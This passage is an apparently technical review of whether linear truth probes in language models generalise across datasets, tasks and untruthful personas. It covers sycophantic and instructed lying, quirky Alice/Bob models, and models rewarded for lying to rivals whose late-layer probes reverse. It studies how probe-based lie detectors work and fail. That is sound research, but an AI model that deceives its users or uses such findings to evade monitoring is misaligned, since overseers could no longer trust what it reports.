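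Haller and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe trained on negated statements separated true from false ones as well as before negation. They take this as a sign that the earlier failures came from the trained probe and not from the model, which appears to contradict Bao and colleagues. The two-direction formula resolves most of the conflict. A probe trained on negated statements can learn t_G − t_P, while one trained on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. The information about truth is present in both cases, as Haller and colleagues found, but in weaker models the two directions differ too much for one probe to work on both kinds of statement, as Bao and colleagues found.

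### Many methods and datasets at once

Most of these studies used one or two families of data, so their results may depend on which datasets the researchers chose. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 post by mishajw on the forum LessWrong, covered far more combinations, with 1,440 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat. Of its 18 datasets, eight came from Burns and colleagues, five from Marks and Tegmark, and five from a paper on representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and steering a model through its activations.

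Probes on early layers transferred poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe used difference in means at layer 21 and was trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries. The author treats the 36% as evidence for a general notion of truth in the model. That is reasonable for the best probes, but the exact percentage means less than it seems to, because guessing can also exceed 80% recovered accuracy on a hard dataset.

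The comparison of methods is more informative. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference in means and corrects it for how the activations vary within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse turns w away from directions with a lot of variation unrelated to truth. LDA beat plain difference in means on data like the training data but did worse on other datasets, probably because the correction fits noise specific to one dataset and each probe had only 400 training questions for estimating it. Marks found the same pattern, and *The Geometry of Truth* applies the correction only when the source and target are the same dataset. A researcher who chose between these two methods by in-distribution accuracy would therefore pick the one that transfers less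 well.

The author also tested the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers include popular misconceptions and other claims that sound likely. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of accuracy elsewhere, 94.6% appeared to measure more than likelihood. Many of them still did worse than asking the model with a well-chosen prompt. Some of TruthfulQA's labels are debatable or out of date, such as those about which countries work the longest hours.

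The datasets formed three clusters in the transfer matrix, one for each source paper. Datasets from the same paper tend to share a prompt format and a kind of task. Burns and colleagues' datasets contain questions with two possible answers, Marks and Tegmark's contain bare statements, and those from the representation-engineering paper contain prompts that end with a question about how plausible an answer is. Because both format and task differ between clusters, the comparison cannot show which of them limits transfer.

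## Transfer across tasks and kinds of truth

A probe that transfers from statements about cities to statements about animals may still fail when the task changes, for example from recalling facts to doing arithmetic. Some researchers think these failures occur because a language model has separate representations of truth for different tasks. Others think the model has a general truth direction, but probes trained on narrow data don't find it.

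### Probes for a model's own mistakes

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four language models write their own answers to questions from ten datasets. The questions included trivia, film casts, maths, the sentiment of film reviews and which person a pronoun refers to. Orgad and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the mark. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC at those tokens was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths.

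Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on datasets other than their own, but a baseline that needs no training did about as well. This baseline is the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. It had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on maths. Transferred probes rarely beat it, and the exceptions were mainly between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" forms of truthfulness.

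Their scoring favoured the probes, because they chose the token and layer using the target dataset and flipped the sign of any probe that scored below 0.5 on it. This makes the weak results more convincing, but the sign flips hide which probes ranked the answers backwards. A probe that only matches the baseline may be using different information. Checking whether the two together beat the baseline alone would settle that.

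Predicting a model's own mistakes also differs from judging a given statement. At the last token of the question, before the model had begun its answer, the probes already had AUROCs of 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on maths, which they could have reached by estimating how hard the question was. But difficulty can't explain everything, because the probe also helped to choose between answers to the same question. When Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model had no preference for the right answer.

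A model may also believe its mistakes. A perfect probe for belief would then mark the wrong answers as true and fail the test. Poor transfer between error detectors is therefore weak evidence about whether a model represents its beliefs in one way or in many.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Their seven datasets included general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and two kinds of maths problem. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most other pairs of datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had cosine similarities below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation of 0.59).

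They then trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the entries that the two probes used overlapped by less than 15%. Even probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself, and so did a more complex probe that combined 16 small neural networks. A weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes also did worse, even with its weights fitted to labels from the seventh task.

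Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of a new task's wrong answers as correct. With its default threshold, the probe accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probe then recognised only 24% of the correct answers, down from 52%.

### Training on forty datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried far more variety. They collected 49 datasets, each with right and wrong answers for the model to read, so their probes judged supplied answers and not the model's own. They kept eight datasets for testing, from three tasks: completing sentences, answering short factual questions and summarising. These are the average accuracies on the eight, in percent, for LLaMA2-7b-chat:

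| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same 41, plus other datasets from the target's task | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| All datasets, including the target | 79.1 | 71.6 |

The first logistic regression probe had an accuracy of 82.3% on TruthfulQA itself. On the other datasets, it recovered 15% of the gap between chance and a ceiling of 79.1% accuracy. Training on 41 datasets raised this to 66%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave an accuracy of 64.8%, or 51% of the gap. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

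Some of this transfer may come from a shortcut. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write convincing wrong answers for many datasets that had none, so a probe could do well on both training and test tasks by detecting GPT-4-turbo's style. Holding out a task would not expose this. But the difference-in-means probe still reached 73% on Story Cloze and 71% on COPA, two test datasets that come with their own wrong answers, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole result.

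Liu and colleagues are optimistic about a universal direction and Azizian and colleagues are not, but their results conflict less than their conclusions. In both studies, probes did worse on a held-out task than probes trained on that task. Liu and colleagues used about seven times as many training datasets, and their question was easier because wrong answers can be written to contain errors the model can detect.

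More controlled data show that probes can transfer to a different task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined statements about cities. But a probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about their truth. Transfer may therefore depend more on how much computation a statement requires than on its subject, although the harder statements were also longer.

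The prompt's wording also mattered. Putting "Is the following correct?" before the simple facts turned their truth directions almost at right angles to the ones found without it. But the same kind of instruction raised the average AUROC for transfer from two-step arithmetic to facts to 0.96.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) proposes that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these.

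They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action, such as giving a jury correct information, is wrong)

Another language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand.

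They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. In the honest cases, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

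In the second dataset, expectation-inverted lying, true and false statements follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies.

Every probe had an in-distribution AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

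How much the two failures reveal depends on the labels. A model told that a physics professor favours answer D may come to believe D, in which case giving D is not a lie and a truth probe should not flag it. Ying and colleagues found that the model switched less often when it was more confident in its first answer. Either sycophancy or sensible updating on an expert's opinion could produce this pattern.

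The labels in the expectation-inverted data are reversed, so a probe that perfectly detected literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on it. A score near 0.5 could mean that the probe detects nothing in this data, or that it responds partly to truth and partly to what the user expects. Probes trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so they had learned something related to literal truth, with the sign reversed.

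To succeed on both kinds of data, the joint probe must give true statements high scores after an ordinary prompt and low scores after the dishonest one. Literal truth alone cannot produce this pattern, so the probe must rely more on a feature whose relation to truth reverses with the prompt, such as the XOR of truth and context.

Probes trained on the factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying better in base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, than in chat models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their AUROC on sycophantic lying was 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The Qwen models showed a similar change only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

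### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity did not explain which pairs of datasets transferred. It was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, although the AUROC between those two was 0.99. Ying and colleagues therefore used a version that takes the target data into account, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS):

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

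Here u is the weight vector of the transferred probe, v is the weight vector of a reference probe trained on the target, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the target, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so MCS is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Suppose two entries of the activation vector each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One probe reads only the first entry, with u = (1, 0), and another reads only the second, with v = (0, 1). The probes have no entries in common and their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, but their MCS is 0.9 because their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The low cosines and non-overlapping entries that Azizian and colleagues found could arise in the same way, so they are poor evidence that the probes detect different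 things. This argument does not affect the poor transfer scores.

Over all pairs of datasets, MCS predicted the transfer AUROC almost perfectly with a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Ordinary cosine similarity had an R² of 0.56. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why. If the reference probe separates the target's true and false examples almost perfectly, its scores are nearly the same as the labels. MCS is then close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. Let d be the distance between the average scores of true and false examples, in standard deviations. With balanced classes and normally distributed scores,

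MCS ≈ d / √(4 + d²)

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Both curves flatten as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 1/√π, or 0.56:

| d | MCS | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The close fit is thus mostly a mathematical consequence of having a good reference probe, so we learn little from it about truth in particular. The same study found an R² of 0.98 for probes that classify gender. The fit was worse, at 0.79, when the reference probe used difference in means, which ignores how activations vary within each class. MCS also requires labelled target data to train the reference probe. Anyone with such data can measure the AUROC directly, so MCS helps explain a transfer failure but can't predict one.

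### What good and bad transfer leave open

Ying and colleagues mainly argue that a general truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer, and that a probe that transfers well may have picked up more than this general direction. A small example confirms both points.

Suppose that true and false statements in task A differ by 2 in the first entry of the activation vector and by 3 in the second. In task B, they differ by 2 in the first entry only. The first entry is therefore general and the second is specific to A. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, except in B's second entry, where it may be larger or absent. A difference-in-means probe trained on A has w = (2, 3). These are its AUROCs and those of a probe that uses only the general entry:

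| Probe | Task A | Task B, second entry very noisy (standard deviation 5) | Task B, second entry constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| General entry only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The trained probe nearly fails on B with the noisy entry, even though a good general direction exists. With the constant entry, the same probe transfers as well as the purely general probe, even though it gives more weight to the specific entry. The transfer score therefore depends on how the target varies as well as on what the probe has learned.

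To find specific and general directions in a real model, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Removing a probe's direction w from an activation h gives

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

so that the old probe scores every example the same. Repeating this on all domains together gave five directions at right angles to one another, each accurate across the domains. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset about concealing insider trading. The researchers then removed these directions and others that several domains shared. Most of the directions they could still find in a single domain were accurate there and close to chance elsewhere.

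They also used LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. After they erased one kind of truth, probes for that kind fell to chance accuracy. New probes for the other kinds still classified their own data perfectly, but transferred well to some domains and failed on others. This is the best evidence for directions of intermediate generality. It also supports the second half of their argument, because the original probes for these domains had transferred well even though the domains also contain domain-specific directions.

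### Whether the model uses these directions

To test whether truth directions affect a model's answers, Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of a truth direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

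Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively.

Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behaviour. But their comparison was uneven, because the test questions were factual, like most of the data behind the specific directions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The training method may also matter, since Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means direction changed a model's output far more than a logistic regression direction that classified about as well. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that models use a general truth direction.

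### Joint training as a transfer test

Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on labelled examples of both kinds of lying, so its scores on both kinds are in-distribution. The scores show that one direction can separate the two classes in every dataset. Ying and colleagues treat this success as confirmation that general directions exist, but it would be possible even if the datasets had no truth feature in common.

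Suppose there are eight unrelated tasks. In each task, true and false statements differ by 6 in one entry of the activation vector, and that entry is different for each task. Every entry has noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on one task is almost perfect on that task and has an AUROC of 0.5 on the others. A joint probe gives all eight entries the same weight. In every task its signal is 6 and its noise has a standard deviation of √8, so its AUROC is Φ(6/√16), or 0.93. This joint probe is the sum of eight unrelated detectors, so it would score 0.5 on a ninth task of the same kind, even though its results on the first eight look like those of a general truth probe.

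Azizian and colleagues' results resemble this example. Their joint probe, trained on all seven tasks, did only slightly worse than the separate probes did on their own tasks. Adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as joint training. Finding five general directions at right angles to each other doesn't rule out such sums, because each domain may contribute several specific features.

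Hewitt and Liang's control tasks suggest one way to tell whether a joint probe uses a shared truth feature or a sum of separate task features. A researcher could swap the "true" and "false" labels in a random half of the datasets and retrain the probe. In the example with eight unrelated tasks, the new probe would do exactly as well by reversing the signs of four weights. If the tasks shared a truth feature, the swapped labels would conflict with the others and accuracy would fall.

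The more direct test is to leave an entire domain out of the joint training, as Liu and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues did. For sycophantic lying, this would mean training a probe on all the other domains together and testing it on sycophancy. Neither existing score measures this, because the 0.55 comes from probes trained on a single kind of truth and the high joint score comes from a probe whose training data included sycophancy. Performance on an unseen domain is also what matters for lie detection. Ying and colleagues advise training on data as varied as possible while still expecting that new kinds of deception may escape detection.

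## Transfer from truthful to untruthful personas

Language models learn from text by many writers, some of whom are wrong. A model can predict such text better if it represents what a speaker will say as well as what is true. A truth probe may then pick up the speaker's opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues showed for unsupervised probes in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They asked Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and built a contrast pair for each review from the two answers. When they added the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice to the prompt ("Alice thinks it is positive"), CCS and two other unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. When they instead ended the prompts with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many CCS probes separated the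 two words perfectly.

Their proof that CCS accepts arbitrary features shows how this can happen. Let h be 1 if Alice thinks the review is positive and 0 if she thinks it is negative. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

so a probe for the review's real sentiment cannot have a lower loss. This probe outputs 1 exactly when Alice's word matches the answer word. About half of the inputs ending in "positive" match, and so do about half of those ending in "negative", so subtracting the average of each group doesn't remove the match. The feature is an XOR of the kind that Marks and Shah later debated. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the probe may detect only whether two words are the same, without the model representing an opinion at all.

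Another of their experiments avoids this problem because Alice never states her opinion on the test example. The prompt shows her naming the topics of short texts correctly, except when the topic is a company, where she gives a wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies while doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic, and so did CCS on a model trained to follow instructions. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on its own training examples, which a linear probe can memorise.

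### Alice, Bob and their mistakes

A probe trained on labelled examples can avoid tracking Alice's opinion if the labels contradict her. This isn't possible when labels are available only for truthful contexts, and Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models to study this case. They finetuned eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob.

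| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's most populous city? |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Does the answer appear in the passage supplied? |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive words? |
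| Does the first sentence imply the second or contradict it? | Does the second sentence contain a word such as "not" or "never"? |
| Did this author write this book? | Is the author's first name right? |
| Is this sum, difference, product, modular sum or square correct? (five datasets) | Is it the correct result with its first digit raised by one? |

Mallen and colleagues chose these rules to resemble plausible mistakes. The rule about "not" and "never", for example, comes from a known flaw in a training dataset. If Bob had simply given the opposite of the right answer, a model would have had to work out the truth in order to reverse it, so finding the truth in its activations would have been unsurprising. Most of Bob's rules don't require this. A model can check a city's longitude, for instance, without knowing its latitude, so it may or may not still represent the right answer in Bob's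 prompts. The arithmetic datasets are an exception, because Bob's rule there starts from the correct result.

The main transfer tests train a probe on one kind of prompt and apply it to another:

- Alice to Bob, on questions of any difficulty
- Bob to Alice, with Bob's answers as the training labels
- Alice's easy questions to Alice's hard ones
- Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

"Easy" means the easiest quarter of a dataset and "hard" the hardest quarter. The measure of difficulty varies: the population of a city, the number of ratings a book has, the size of the smaller number in a sum, or how badly a set of other models predicted the answer. Mallen and colleagues regard transfer from easy questions with the truthful persona to hard questions with the untruthful one as the most important test. It mimics the situation of a user who can label only easy questions, on which the model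 is truthful, but needs answers to hard questions, on which it may not be.

### How much the probes recovered

These are the values of PGR, the share of the performance gap recovered:

| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
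| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The best method recovered 89% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. Its success on hard questions did not depend on the arithmetic datasets, since it recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres and 86% for implication and contradiction. The models therefore seem to represent the right answer even when they don't need it to follow Bob's rule. Larger and more capable base models also showed better transfer.

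Mallen and colleagues considered three possibilities. A model might represent a character's knowledge only in that character's prompts, or represent every character's knowledge all the time. It might also represent the truth everywhere and adjust its answer to suit the character at the end, which they call the chameleon hypothesis. When they trained probes on Bob's answers and applied them to Alice's prompts, the probes didn't follow the model's output either. This favours the second possibility, at least for models with two characters. Mallen and colleagues doubt that it extends much further, because they find it implausible that an ordinary language model represents Jennifer Aniston's knowledge when processing most text.

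The good results come from middle layers, since early layers contain little information a probe can use. On late layers, transfer was much less predictable, and some probes that did well on Alice's prompts tracked the model's false output on Bob's. The final layer still encoded the truth, since a logistic regression probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions there, against 0.867 for the same method on Alice's. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts can fail to find the truth because, in those prompts, the correct answer is also the output the model is about to give.

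One advantage of CCS was that its transfer score closely followed its in-distribution score, so a CCS probe that did well on Alice's prompts rarely switched to following the output on Bob's. But training on everything, including Bob's hard questions, reduced the share it recovered from 0.54 to 0.15, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose the sign. One would expect the extra data to help, since CCS needs no labels. A likely reason for the drop, which Farquhar and colleagues found, is that the mixed data contain two characters with different opinions, and CCS has no means of preferring the truth to either opinion or to some other prominent difference.

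Varying the prompt wording did similar harm. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt format with a mixture of ten or more for Mistral 7B, the share that CCS recovered fell from 0.67 to −0.01. The share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. The CCS figure rose back to 0.52 when every prompt in the mixture ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?" CCS therefore depends on uniform wording, which real conversations don't have.

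### Flagging a change instead of reading the truth

Someone who can't trust a probe's answer might still notice that the model has begun to work differently. To test this, Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of the probes at all layers into one vector x for each of Alice's easy questions, and computed the average μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors. They then scored each new question by how unusual its vector was:

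distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This anomaly detector needs no examples of untruthful behaviour. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, depending on the probes.

The detector might have been responding to the name Bob rather than to false answers, though the differences between datasets give some evidence against this. The AUROCs were between 0.69 and 0.90 on capitals, science questions and authors, where the models learned to answer only slightly differently for Bob, and close to 1 on most other datasets. A detector that responded only to the name would have done equally well on all of them. But 0.90 is far above chance for a model whose behaviour hardly changes, so the name may have had some effect. Testing a third character with a new name and correct answers would show how often the detector wrongly flags correct answers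 as false.

### Whether a trained quirk resembles real untruthfulness

A quirky model is an easy case in several ways. Its finetuning rewards correct answers in Alice's prompts, so the model has to remain able to produce them. A single name also marks every change in behaviour. Mallen and colleagues also changed the models' weights only slightly, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best method fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

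They also describe a harder case that their models don't cover. A model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives correct answers wherever people can check, as ARC's human simulator does. There would then be no truthful context to train on, only contexts where this process gives the same answers as a truthful one.

The effect of a false persona on truth probes seems to depend on how the model was trained. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical people such as Darwin. They measured how truth probes scored false claims that the person would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light. On a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, finetuning on 300 answers in character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained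 the model to describe itself as the character, raised it by 0.12.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared these personas with "emergent misalignment", in which finetuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. In the misaligned model, the scores of false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When a user challenged a false claim the model had just made, the model with simple finetuning defended it 14% of the time, the more thoroughly trained character 62% and the misaligned model 56%. The comparison is uneven, because claims about atrocities are unlike claims about the aether. Still, a quirky model most closely resembles the persona made by simple finetuning, so probes may do worse on models that training has changed more deeply.

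Researchers can also use untruthful models that were not created for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, trains truthfulness probes on Chinese models. Such models make the test more realistic, but researchers have to establish separately what the models know.

### Instructing a model to answer falsely

An even easier method is to ask an ordinary model for false answers. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge factual statements under an honest instruction, a neutral one, or a deceptive one that told them to judge incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive instruction cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 10%. It worked less well on some of the other six models, and Mistral-7B still judged 92% of the statements correctly.

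Long and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the answer that the instruction called for. The probes worked under all three instructions, best in the middle layers or somewhat later. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps its factual knowledge and switches the answer late in its processing. The claim about factual knowledge follows from their data. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for the required answer gives a probe for the truth. But they trained separate probes for each instruction, so their results don't show whether a probe trained under the honest instruction would work under the deceptive one.

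Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of them active. The average features under the deceptive instruction moved sharply away from those under the honest one, especially around layers 10 to 16 of Llama, while the neutral and honest averages stayed close. They describe this as a flip in truthful representations, but they averaged each feature over true and false statements together. Suppose a feature is active for true statements under the honest instruction and for false statements under the deceptive one. If half the statements are true, its average is the same under both instructions, so this measure would miss the reversal that would make a probe fail. The shift they found may come largely from features that respond to the instruction itself.

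### A secret told to allies and inverted for rivals

Jayabahu tested the transfer that Long and colleagues did not, using a game in which every label is exact. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1". A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, using a code that is redrawn on every trial, such as "reply L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1". A probe therefore can't identify the bit just by detecting which letter comes next.

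With an ally, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, and with a rival they are always opposite. This is a case of perfect aliasing, so an ally-trained probe's AUROCs for the two labels on rival trials must add up to 1. To find out which of the two scores is high, Jayabahu had to run the experiment. Some models learned the game by reinforcement learning, with +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for telling a rival a falsehood, and penalties for the reverse. Others only received an instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu then compared probes trained on ally trials with probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials. These are the AUROCs for the secret bit on new rival trials at the final layer:

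| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same bit | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The score of 1.000 on the same activations shows that the information is still present. As a detector of the prescribed answer, the ally-trained probe has an AUROC of 0.994. Without these two results, the score of 0.006 might suggest that training had taught Gemma to hide what it knows.

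The last row shows that the reversal doesn't always happen. This Llama model learned to give every rival the same bit, which is false about half the time, and its ally-trained probe still mostly tracked the truth. Anyone who did not split the answers by the secret bit would mistake its 47% "deception rate" for partial deception.

The mixed probe's perfect score has three limitations. First, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. Second, the mixed probe had about 700 training examples against 350, and it needed correct labels from rival trials. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. Third, the probe's ability to read the bit doesn't show that the model uses it. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations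 of the rewarded Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### When the model has to infer the bit

To address the first limit, Jayabahu also used prompts that don't state the bit. One gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and defines the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but on these prompts it stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 by layer 24. The delay suggests that the model computes the bit before a probe can read it.

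But the models played this version badly. In one run, Gemma gave allies correct answers 73% of the time and rivals false answers 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning never produced a model that inferred the bit and lied only to rivals. The most striking result, a nearly reversed probe on a model that lied perfectly, was therefore seen only when the prompt stated the bit.

### Two probes that pass the same test

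A further experiment shows that the in-distribution score can provide little information. Jayabahu tested 15 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. The "frozen" probe was trained on the ally trials from one wording, which served as the reference. For each of the other 14 wordings, Jayabahu also trained a new probe on that wording's ally trials.

On rival trials, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across the 14 wordings, while the frozen probe scored at least 0.875 on every wording. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Both probes were given the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes. The new probes' low scores therefore don't show that some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth.

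Researchers who compare prompts or models need both frozen and refitted probes, because a frozen probe shows whether one fixed direction still works and a refitted probe shows whether any direction does. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the stated-bit game to a rewarded Gemma model that had to infer the bit, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, but new probes trained on that task reached 1.000.

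### Why the two studies reached opposite results

Mallen et al. and Jayabahu both trained probes in truthful contexts and tested them in untruthful ones. Mallen et al.'s quirky-model probes mostly kept tracking the truth, while Jayabahu's ally-trained probes mostly reversed.

Much of the difference comes from which layer is probed. Jayabahu's main figures are for the final layer, where the model is about to produce its answer. In the rewarded Gemma models, the ally-trained probes still tracked the truth at layer 16 of 42 and began to fail somewhere between layers 16 and 26. Mallen and colleagues' rule of using the earliest informative layer would very probably select a layer well before the reversal if applied to the stated-bit game. They had also seen late layers follow the output, so the two studies agree on this point.

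Choosing an earlier layer may not help when the model has to compute the answer. In the run where Gemma inferred the bit, the ally-trained probe did not detect the truth well at any layer Jayabahu sampled, with an AUROC on rival trials between 0.374 and 0.551. The model was an unreliable player in this run, which weakens the evidence. But stating the bit makes it unusually easy to find a layer that works, because the bit is available from the start. If a model works out the truth and its answer at about the same depth, there may be no layer that holds one without the other.

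The task also affects how bad a failure looks. A rival's prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that follows it perfectly has an AUROC of 0. Bob is often right, and a probe that predicts his answers has an average AUROC of 0.53 for the truth on the hard questions. The same tendency to follow the output would therefore put a probe far below chance in Jayabahu's game but near chance in the quirky models. To allow for this in their Alice-to-Bob test, Mallen and colleagues also scored the probes on only the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, and the probes still followed Alice's answers.

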